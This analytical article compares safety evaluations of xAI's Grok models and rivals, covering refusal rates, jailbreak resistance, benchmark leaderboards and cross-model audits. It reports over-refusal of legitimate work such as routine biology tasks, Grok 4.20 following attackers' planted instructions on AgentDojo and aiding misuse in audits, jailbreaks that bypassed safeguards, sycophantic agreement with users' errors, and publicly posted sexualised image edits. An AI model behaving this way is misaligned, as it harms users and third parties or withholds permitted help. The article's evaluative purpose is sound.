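Grok 4.1 seems to have answered fewer harmful requests when they came with a jailbreak, probably because of how xAI defines the test. The test measures whether a jailbreak makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise have refused, so the jailbreak rates probably leave out requests that Grok would have answered anyway.

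Between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, the share of plain harmful requests that Grok answered fell from 5–7% to 0%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Both figures come from the multilingual test, so the improvement is probably real. But Grok 4.20 accepted 30% of malicious AgentHarm tasks, about twice the rate of Grok 4.1 with reasoning on. If xAI ran only the 110 basic tasks, that is 33 tasks, including fraud and cybercrime. xAI described this result by saying that the model "refuses most requests", the same comment it had made about Grok 4.1.

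Performance worsened even more on AgentDojo, where Grok 4.20 followed an attacker's planted instructions in a third of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

xAI explains neither change. One possibility is that the refusal training consisted mostly of chat requests while the rest of the training rewarded the model for finishing tasks. Another is that Grok 4.20 simply became more obedient, including towards instructions it should have ignored.

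An audit that xAI ran on three versions of Grok gives some support to the second explanation. The company adapted Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. A person writes a short description of a situation, and an auditing model turns it into a detailed scenario that pressures Grok to misbehave. The table shows the share of scenarios in which Grok cooperated with misuse.

| Scenario | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
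|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent with tools | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| System prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

xAI attributes the 32% to Grok 4.20's improved ability to follow system prompts. Business customers write their own system prompts, so a customer who wants to run a scam can tell Grok to help with it. xAI trained an earlier programming model to rank the safety policy above the customer's instructions, and Grok 4.20 evidently doesn't do this reliably.

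The 0% for harmful chat requests comes from a much easier test than the audit. That test uses single messages and takes its jailbreaks from a fixed set of templates, while the auditor generates a new situation each time. Grok 4.20 also answered 0% of the requests when a jailbreak template was in the system message, but it cooperated in almost a third of the audit's scenarios when the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI doesn't say how many scenarios it ran, so the difference between 14% for Grok 4.20 and 19% for Grok 4 in chat could be chance.

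Grok 4.1's rise to 33% is harder to dismiss. xAI had advertised that version's more natural dialogue, and in a separate test the model agreed with users' mistaken suggestions 19% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 7% for Grok 4. A more agreeable model may also be easier to misuse, though xAI's figures can't establish the link. Grok 4.20 agreed with mistaken suggestions only 4% of the time and complied with far less misuse in chat.

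xAI also let outside evaluators test the refusals of an early version of Grok 4.20, mainly on catastrophic risks. It hasn't published what they found.

### Grok 4.5 and HackerBench

By the time Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, xAI had become part of SpaceX and was operating under the name SpaceXAI. Axios reported that the company was marketing the model more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI published the safety results in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the release, compared with six weeks for Grok 4.

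SpaceXAI writes there that it does not restrict any legitimate use. It also says that it trained the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes, and that a system prompt instructs the model not to refuse harmless or hypothetical ones. Filters for weapons, self-harm, child sexual abuse material and cyberattacks "may" be added at runtime. Customers can reach Grok 4.5 through SpaceXAI's API, the coding tool Cursor, Microsoft Office add-ins and resellers such as OpenRouter, but the company doesn't say which of these routes include the filters.

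On the general test, Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests. Grok 4.20 had complied with 0%, but SpaceXAI had since added requests whose bad intent was well hidden, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Grok 4.5 was worse. With jailbreaks, in single messages and longer conversations, it complied with 0.73%. Grok 4.5 refused between 96.7% and 97.9% of dangerous questions about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. SpaceXAI says it used paired harmless prompts in its general safety tests to guard against false refusals, but it doesn't report how many of them the model refused.

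SpaceXAI's results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 leave out AgentHarm and AgentDojo, the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly. These would be among the most useful safety figures for models sold mainly to do agentic work, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem.

The company does report both error rates for cybersecurity. Its internal test, HackerBench, resembles capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into practice systems. It contains harmless tasks that a model should complete and requests it should refuse. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the July results and adds two models, including Grok 4.6. In the last column below, every reply counts as either compliance or a refusal.

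| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests answered | Harmless tasks refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.93 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% | 0.64 |

Taken at face value, SpaceXAI's figures put both Grok models ahead of every rival. They answered at most a third as many of the requests that SpaceXAI wanted refused, and they refused no harmless tasks. SpaceXAI was known for a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions", but its figures now showed its models refusing more cybersecurity requests than Claude or GPT.

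SpaceXAI decided which HackerBench requests a model should refuse, and the results depend heavily on that choice. It first called the left-hand figure "harmful compliance". Six days later, SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* renamed it "harmful/dual-use compliance" and explained that the set includes borderline requests. A dual-use request, such as a question about how a known exploit works, helps defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI or Anthropic may allow some of these requests on purpose, and HackerBench would count each of those answers as an error. But Grok's training presumably follows the same policy as the test.

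HackerBench's harmless tasks also look easy. In CyberGym, a separate benchmark, models have to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, which security teams do in order to fix them. According to the original version of the card, Opus 4.8 refused every one of these tasks. It refused none of HackerBench's harmless tasks, so those probably differ greatly from the security work that triggers Anthropic's safeguards. A test with more borderline harmless tasks might show differences in the models' false refusals, too.

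SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If about 90 were harmless, GPT-5.5's 1.1% false refusal rate would be a single refusal, and a model that refused none of them could still refuse around 3% of harmless tasks across a larger set.

Protection against cyberattacks matters more for these models than it did for Grok 4, which xAI considered too weak at hacking to need cyber filters. Without safeguards, Grok 4.5 reproduced about 80% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, roughly as many as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

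Despite SpaceXAI's low jailbreak rate, attackers who developed their own methods could still defeat Grok 4.5's safeguards. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found these safeguards far cheaper to defeat than those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It took only $58 to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. Grok 4.5 ranks well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on HackerBench, but the order reverses when the user is determined to get round the refusals. A model can be good at recognising harmful requests and still be vulnerable to attack, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro was.

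### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 followed in August 2026. SpaceXAI writes that the new model generally refuses harmful requests more reliably than Grok 4.5, and most of the figures support this.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, general test | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Answered under SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Answered on StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
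| Answered under long jailbreak conversations | not reported | 1.0% |
| Self-harm conversations handled badly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dangerous biology questions refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry questions refused | 96.7% | 100% |
| Most sensitive dual-use biology questions refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |

The large improvement on jailbreaks came on a test set that SpaceXAI maintains and that includes attacks its staff discovered. On StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, the compliance rate is still low but more than doubled, so the 0.04% figure does not mean the model is nearly immune to jailbreaks.

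Grok 4.6 refused nine in ten of the dual-use biology questions, even though a policy about clear criminal intent would let it answer them. SpaceXAI describes the questions as non-malicious, though the answers could help someone build a biological weapon. The company evidently applies a stricter rule to the most dangerous biology, giving more weight to what an answer could do than to why the user wants it. That choice is defensible, but it means that Grok refuses some legitimate researchers. SpaceXAI says it ran its biology tests without production safeguards unless it stated otherwise, so these refusals probably come from training rather than a filter.

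SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model has new safeguards and that, according to SpaceX, it set records on HackerBench and on a biology test by the company LatchBio. The report gives no scores. Because Grok 4.7 uses a new base model, SpaceXAI had to train it to refuse again, and Grok 4.6's error rates are a poor guide to Grok 4.7's.

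### Biology tasks in disguise

LatchBio's test comes closer than HackerBench to an independent measurement of both error rates. According to Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026), it contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 "red-team" tasks that look like normal research but conceal a hazard, for example in a mislabelled data file. A model that reacts to words such as "toxin" will refuse routine work and miss the disguised hazards.

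Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which contained concealed hazards. Many of the combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as red-team tasks. Most refusals came from filters in the developers' APIs, which acted before the model had looked at the files. Grok's service also has such filters. An August 2026 paper reported that the service blocked 19 of 200 requests to Grok 4.20.

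Grok at first missed most of the hazards. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, it and GPT-5.5 correctly refused 13% to 20% of red-team tasks, depending on the framing. Grok 4.6 did better, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). It completed 64.8% of the routine tasks and caught 59.2% of the disguised hazards, and no other tested model got above 50% on both.

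That threshold is low, because a system that tossed a coin to decide whether to refuse each task would score about 50% on both measures. Each of Grok's rivals scored below that on at least one. Grok 4.6's Youden's J is 0.24 if every routine task it didn't complete counts as a refusal. Its HackerBench score was 0.93, and its predecessor, Grok 4.20, had the highest J of the leading models in a separate test of written biology questions. Judging a request from its wording is evidently much easier than finding a hazard hidden in a data file.

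Few real laboratory tasks are weapons work in disguise. If one in a thousand were, a system with Grok 4.6's rates would refuse about 590 legitimate tasks for each dangerous one it caught. Routine work would probably cause fewer refusals, because LatchBio chose tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Even so, a third is a lot of legitimate work to refuse, and xAI writes that it considers the risk from false refusals "equally serious" to the risk of aiding malicious use.

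xAI credits the improvement to the model's own reasoning. Grok 4.6 often inspects the files, notices that they don't match the stated purpose and then refuses. This is what training a model to reason about intent is meant to achieve, and a filter that reads only the request could not do it. The score belongs to one moment, however. LatchBio tested the version that the company was serving some time after the launch and found it significantly better than versions it had tested earlier. A laboratory that tried Grok before then may have had quite a different experience.

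### The image edits of early 2026

These refusal rates cover only text, so they don't measure Grok's most notorious failure, which involved image editing. In early 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the edited pictures publicly, under the original photographs. After regulators in several countries intervened, X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

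xAI had published its safety results for Grok 4.1 only weeks earlier. They included filters against child sexual abuse material and a low rate of harmful answers, but no test of generating or editing images. A text test would probably have missed the problem anyway. The words "put her in a bikini" show no criminal intent and are harmless if the picture is of a shop mannequin. What makes the request abusive is the photograph and the lack of consent, and a judge that reads only the text sees neither.

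The results xAI published for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 still included no test of image edits, although the model could call the company's image generator on X. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 later complied with 0.0% of requests in SpaceXAI's child safety test. These models accept pictures but produce only text, so the result does not cover the tool that made the images.

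## General safety leaderboards: HELM Safety and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Most of the refusal figures in xAI's model cards come from tests xAI wrote itself. Public leaderboards are a useful check because they test every developer's models on the same questions. Grok 4 scored only 0.40 out of 1 on HarmBench in Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, although xAI had reported an answer rate of 0.00 on harmful requests.

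### How HELM Safety works

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Safety in November 2024 because developers were reporting safety results on different tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models.

HELM Safety averages a model's scores on five tests, and a higher score means a safer model. Two of the tests are HarmBench and XSTest. The third, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and the fourth, AnthropicRedTeam, has nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B score the replies on these four tests. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and does not measure refusals.

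The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, retrieved these scores on 3 November 2025.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average, including BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
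| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The averages understate the differences between the models. HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, and the other tests barely separate the six models. Grok 4 has a respectable average of 0.84 even though it did badly on HarmBench, the one test that was still difficult.

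Another Stanford leaderboard, for AIR-Bench, produced a similar order, so the low HarmBench scores were not specific to one set of prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes AIR-Bench as 5,694 requests that violate government regulations or company policies, scored by the share a model refuses. In November 2025 GPT-5 scored 0.93, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.90, R1 0.48 and Grok 4 0.40, according to the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

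### Whether the permissive models did better on harmless questions

The XSTest scores give little sign that models which answer more harmful requests also make fewer false refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, Grok 4 tied with GPT-5, and R1 came last.

XSTest's combined score covers 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, so two models could reach 0.97 by making opposite mistakes. But a score this high leaves little room for mistakes of either kind. Suppose the judges mark every reply as simply right or wrong. A model with score $s$ then makes $450(1-s)$ mistakes, and if all of them are false refusals,

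$$\text{highest possible false refusal rate} = \frac{450(1-s)}{250} = 1.8(1-s)$$

That means Grok 4 and GPT-5 each refused at most 5.4% of the harmless questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 7.2% and R1 at most 9%. Grok 4 could have beaten Claude on these questions by at most about 7 percentage points, and only if Grok 4 refused none of them and all of Claude's mistakes were false refusals. Claude beat Grok 4 by 52 points on HarmBench.

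By the same calculation, Grok 4 complied harmfully with at most about 7% of XSTest's unsafe questions, so a failure like the one on HarmBench isn't hidden in the combined score. Stanford has released the response to every XSTest question, so a researcher could calculate both rates exactly.

Harder harmless questions might reveal a larger benefit from rarely refusing. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test about national security and public safety, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 out of 100 but the highest over-refusal score of any model, above 21. XSTest's easier questions might not have revealed this substantial drawback.

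### Why Grok 4 scored 0.40 when xAI reported 0.00

xAI and Stanford tested the same model under very different conditions. Jailbreaks seem the obvious explanation, since Kaiyom and colleagues describe HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaks work. Mazeika and colleagues did originally wrap their requests in 16 attack methods, but HELM puts each request to the model directly. Grok 4 got its 0.40 on plain requests.

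xAI's English prompts all showed clear criminal intent, whereas HarmBench requests need not state any purpose, and many are for things that xAI's narrow policy doesn't cover. For example, Grok 4 can provide song lyrics without breaking that policy, but a HarmBench judge may mark the reply as a failure.

A narrow policy can't excuse every failure, though, because HarmBench also covers cybercrime and chemical and biological harm. Grok 4 still explained how to make sarin after xAI had published its score of zero.

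The system prompt differed too. xAI had put its refusal policy in the system prompt, but HELM runs SimpleSafetyTests without one, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*. HELM also runs XSTest, and probably HarmBench, without a system prompt. SplxAI had found that Grok 4 resisted almost no attacks without a system prompt and nearly all with one, so the missing policy could have lowered the HELM score considerably.

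But Grok 4 scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests with no system prompt. Those requests are blunt and concern severe harms, so they are the closest in HELM to xAI's own test. Grok 4 scored about 8 points lower on them, without xAI's policy in the system prompt, than it did on xAI's test with the policy. It scored another 52 points lower on HarmBench, which has a much wider range of requests. On this rough comparison, the choice of requests explains most of the gap between the xAI and HarmBench results. Running HarmBench with xAI's policy in the system prompt would show how much of the drop the policy could have prevented.

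HELM's judging method probably didn't lower Grok 4's score. xAI used a judge model to check whether Grok had refused, while HELM uses judges to rate how harmful a reply is. A harmless reply that isn't a refusal might therefore count against Grok in xAI's test but shouldn't in HELM's.

xAI's zero was thus a fair report of how Grok 4 handled openly criminal requests in English under xAI's own instructions. It was a poor guide to what a business would get if it used the model without those instructions or expected it to follow a broader policy.

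### HELM results for newer models

By 31 May 2026, when the Future of Life Institute retrieved the scores again, the low-refusal models had drifted apart.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest | BBQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
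| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Grok's HarmBench score more than doubled and its AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40 to 0.77, while its XSTest score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Since Grok 4, xAI had trained refusals into the model and widened its policy to cover any clear intent to break the law. Both changes should raise a HarmBench score, and they apparently did so without causing many false refusals on easy questions. HarmBench had been public for two years by then, so some of the improvement may reflect training on similar requests.

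Mistral Large 3 is the clearest case of a permissive model that gains little from being permissive. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on XSTest but scored half as high as Opus on HarmBench, a gap of 47 percentage points. Even if all of Opus's XSTest mistakes were false refusals and none of Mistral's were, Mistral would lead by about 11 points on harmless questions.

The averages in this table are less reliable than the individual scores because of BBQ. Gemini's 0.00 on this multiple-choice test is far worse than guessing, and the most likely cause is a technical fault, such as Gemini giving its answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognise. Gemini's average matches the mean of its other four scores, so it apparently excludes the zero, but the averages for Grok and Mistral include their low BBQ scores. Without BBQ, Grok 4.3 would average about 0.94 and lead Gemini clearly,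 while Mistral Large 3 would rise to about 0.81 and remain well behind both.

A low combined score on XSTest doesn't show which kind of error a model made. Gemini's 0.75 could mean that it refused 45% of the safe questions or that it answered 56% of the unsafe ones. Its HarmBench score makes the second unlikely, but a technical fault is possible here as well.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

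A newer leaderboard, the Safety Index, includes both error rates in its score. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations: versions of FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety, plus the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. That last test addresses a weakness that low-refusal models share with their rivals. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

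Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. This makes it difficult for a model to score well by reacting to the subject alone, since a model that refuses everything about pathogens loses credit on the harmless biology questions. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, argues for measuring safeguards and false refusals together because stronger safeguards can cause more false refusals, but researchers often test the two separately.

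The final score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The ranking can depend on how much more weight refusals get. The table below applies three invented weights to the XSTest results for Mistral 7B and its contemporaries, counting partial refusals as refusals and assuming an arithmetic mean.

| Model | Equal weights | Two thirds on refusals | Four fifths on refusals |
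|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.6 | 96.9 | 97.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 88.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 85.2 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no prompt | 67.2 | 56.8 | 48.5 |
| Refuses everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Answers everything | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

With equal weights, the score is Youden's J on a different scale, and Mistral's model without a prompt scores higher than a model that refuses everything. With two thirds of the weight on refusals, Mistral's unprompted model scores lower than the model that refuses everything, even though the latter is useless. With four fifths of the weight on refusals, the overcautious Llama 2 also overtakes Mistral's model with a prompt. GPT-4 ranks first under all three weightings because it did well on both kinds of question.

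If one request in a hundred is harmful, a weight of two thirds makes one harmful answer count as much as 198 false refusals. That ratio would be far too high for minor harms, but Artificial Analysis leaves those out.

The index covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, such as chemical and biological weapons, child sexual abuse and offensive hacking. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context.

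This choice should help a developer with a narrow refusal policy. Requests for song lyrics and political misinformation probably lowered Grok 4's HarmBench score, but they wouldn't count here. A DeepSeek model would presumably lose no points for refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square either. Artificial Analysis has postponed some subjects that matter a great deal for Grok to future versions. They include non-consensual sexual imagery, which caused the scandal over Grok's image edits, and malicious tool calls, which are close to what Grok 4.20 handled badly in AgentHarm.

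How a model is accessed also affects its ranking. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models, such as Claude and current versions of Grok, through their developers' own services, where filters can block a request. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The index therefore compares Grok, along with any filters in its developer's service, to the DeepSeek model alone.

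Artificial Analysis justifies this as a simulation of what a motivated actor could do, and such a person would download DeepSeek's weights and skip the filters. A bank choosing between hosted services is in a different position, because it can add Mistral's guardrails or its own filter. Filters also block some harmless requests, so running without them may improve an open model's score on the harmless half of the test. But the index gives extra weight to refusals, so this gain is unlikely to make up for the harmful requests the filters would have caught.

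Artificial Analysis published the index alongside a list of risks it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nous Research is among the project's supporters, even though its own refusal test gives models credit for answering in 29 of 32 sensitive categories. The two positions are compatible if Nous objects only to refusals outside the most severe harms, but its models would have to reliably refuse requests involving those harms to do well on the new index.

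### The Future of Life Institute's failing grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe. They also develop the three main low-refusal model families, so the grades could be mistaken for a measure of how rarely their models refuse.

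However, the institute graded the companies, and refusals were a small part of the evidence. Seven experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas, including whistleblower policies, plans for controlling superhuman AI and support for regulation. Four of the nine indicators in the "current harms" area came from benchmarks. The experts could choose their own weights, but with equal weights those four would make up about 7% of a company's overall grade. Some of the four also measure things like truthfulness and fairness.

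xAI's own record shows how far the grades can diverge from refusal rates. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, its overall grade fell from D to F while Grok's HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.91. On current harms xAI got an F and DeepSeek a D−, although Grok 4.3 did much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on HarmBench. Reviewers criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised image edits, which are outside the scope of HarmBench. Alibaba's Qwen had the highest HELM average in the table above, and Alibaba still received only a D−.

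The companies also lost marks for missing documents and unanswered questions. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, and none of the three failing companies returned the institute's survey. These omissions are reasonable grounds for distrusting a company, but they don't show whether its chatbot will explain how to make a bomb. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also notes that the grades are averaged expert opinions, not an audit of models in use. For Mistral, at least, the grade agrees with the refusal results, and the institute told the company to improve its weak benchmark scores.

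The institute's evidence also includes results from the Center for AI Safety, which don't rank the models consistently from cautious to permissive. On virology questions that experts had marked as too dangerous to answer, Grok 4.3 answered 44%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 answered 84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 answered all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly all. In a test of attacks on AI agents, where a lower score is safer, Grok 4.3 scored 90 out of 100, almost as badly as DeepSeek and Mistral, while Claude and GPT-5.5 scored between 41 and 45.

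## Audits of many models at once: do fewer false refusals mean more harmful compliance?

Two large comparisons examined whether models with fewer false refusals also have higher harmful compliance rates, and they reached opposite results. Cui and colleagues found this pattern across most of the 32 models they tested with OR-Bench in 2024. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between the two rates among 21 models.

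A correlation near −1 between the rates of false refusal and harmful compliance would mean a strict trade-off, and one near 0 would mean no relation. Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmless prompts and refusing toxic ones, which is equivalent to −0.89 between the two error rates. Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032 between the error rates.

### The trade-off in OR-Bench

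Cui and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 hard but harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones from OR-Bench, without a system prompt. They counted it as a failure whenever a model did not refuse a toxic prompt. The table shows results for ten of the models.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
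| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Mistral Small | 13.3% | 20.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last version | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |

The trade-off is clear when the very cautious models are compared with the rest, but it mostly disappears among the models that refuse little. GPT-4 Turbo and the last GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the same share of harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more than ten times as many toxic ones. GPT-4o did better on both measures than all three Mistral models in the test. Among the 11 models that refused fewer than 15% of the hard prompts, the correlation between the two errors is about −0.2, which could easily be chance.

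The hard prompts also exaggerate how cautious the models that refused most were. Cui and colleagues chose these prompts based on refusals by several models, including Claude 3 Opus, which refused only 9% of the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts.

### The 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas ran open-weight models on their own machines, so no developer's filters were active. Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and five had between 32 and 72 billion. They tested the models on OR-Bench's full set, XSTest, and two collections about social groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has about 251,000 statements, half of them toxic, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia.

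This produced over 7.1 million replies. Two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The main results use the Llama judge's labels.

OR-Bench separates the models best, because BOLD contains no toxic prompts and all but three models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. These are some of the OR-Bench results.

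| Model | False refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two Qwen models did well on both measures, with few false refusals and little harmful compliance. DeepSeek-R1-7B also had few false refusals but often complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B rarely complied with harmful requests but had a moderate number of false refusals. Airavata, a small Indian model, had many false refusals and still complied with a substantial share of harmful requests.

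Of these last four models, Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless prompts and answered fewer harmful ones than either Llama-3-8B or Airavata, although its lead over Llama on harmful answers was only about one prompt. Llama-3-8B also did better than Airavata on both measures. No model did better than DeepSeek-R1-7B on both, because DeepSeek refused the fewest harmless prompts. But its refusal rate on those prompts was only half a percentage point lower than Qwen's, and its harmful compliance rate was nearly 30 points higher.

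Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the audit's frontier, the set of models that no other model beats. Mistral is there because it refused about 105 fewer of the 80,359 harmless prompts than Qwen did. Few people would accept that small gain in exchange for Mistral's roughly 90 harmful answers to the 655 toxic prompts, when Qwen gave none.

The audit's XSTest percentages need correcting because they correspond to whole numbers of replies only if the denominator is all 450 questions. False refusals can occur only on the 250 safe questions, and harmful compliance only on the 200 unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate therefore appears to be 28%, not the published 12.44%, and is close to its OR-Bench result. The same correction raises Llama-3-8B's false refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6%.

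### Why the two correlations differ

Airavata accounts for part of the difference. It made many false refusals and often complied with harmful requests, and its false refusal rate was nearly four times the next highest. Without it, the correlation in the audit's published results moves to about −0.38. Cui and colleagues also correlated the models' ranks, which limits the influence of a single extreme model, whereas the audit's figure uses the rates themselves. Correlating ranks for the audit's models gives about −0.32 with Airavata included. That is a weak trade-off, and with so few models it could be due to chance.

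The choice of models matters more. Cui and colleagues tested eight well-known families, and the most cautious models in their ranking were mostly from Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5. The audit has no proprietary models, but it includes several small regional ones, such as Jais from the Middle East and Teuken from Europe, that refused 3% to 5% of harmless prompts and still answered 9% to 15% of toxic ones harmfully. It also includes the newer Qwen models, which made few errors of either kind. Neither group fits the pattern that a trade-off would produce.

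The two studies also measured harm differently, since a rebuttal of a hateful request counts as a failure in Cui and colleagues' test but as a safe answer in the audit. Three of the models in both studies can be compared directly because each study reports their results on OR-Bench's full set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmless refused, Cui and colleagues | Harmless refused, Al Hasan and Biswas | Toxic not refused, Cui and colleagues | Toxic answered harmfully, Al Hasan and Biswas |
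|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.4% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 4.3% |

In the first study, the fewer harmless prompts these models refused, the more harmful ones they complied with. In the second, Llama 2 is slightly better than Llama 3 on both measures. The studies also found different false refusal rates on the same harmless prompts. The most obvious reason is that Cui and colleagues searched the replies to these prompts for stock refusal phrases, while the audit used a judge model.

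A single model may face a trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and answering harmless ones, even if comparisons between models show none. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be helpful and safe, and all four refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only 10 on harmless ones. A general instruction to be careful therefore increases false refusals, but the size of the increase depends on how well the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo without a system prompt still refused more toxic prompts and fewer harmless ones than Mistral Large did with one.

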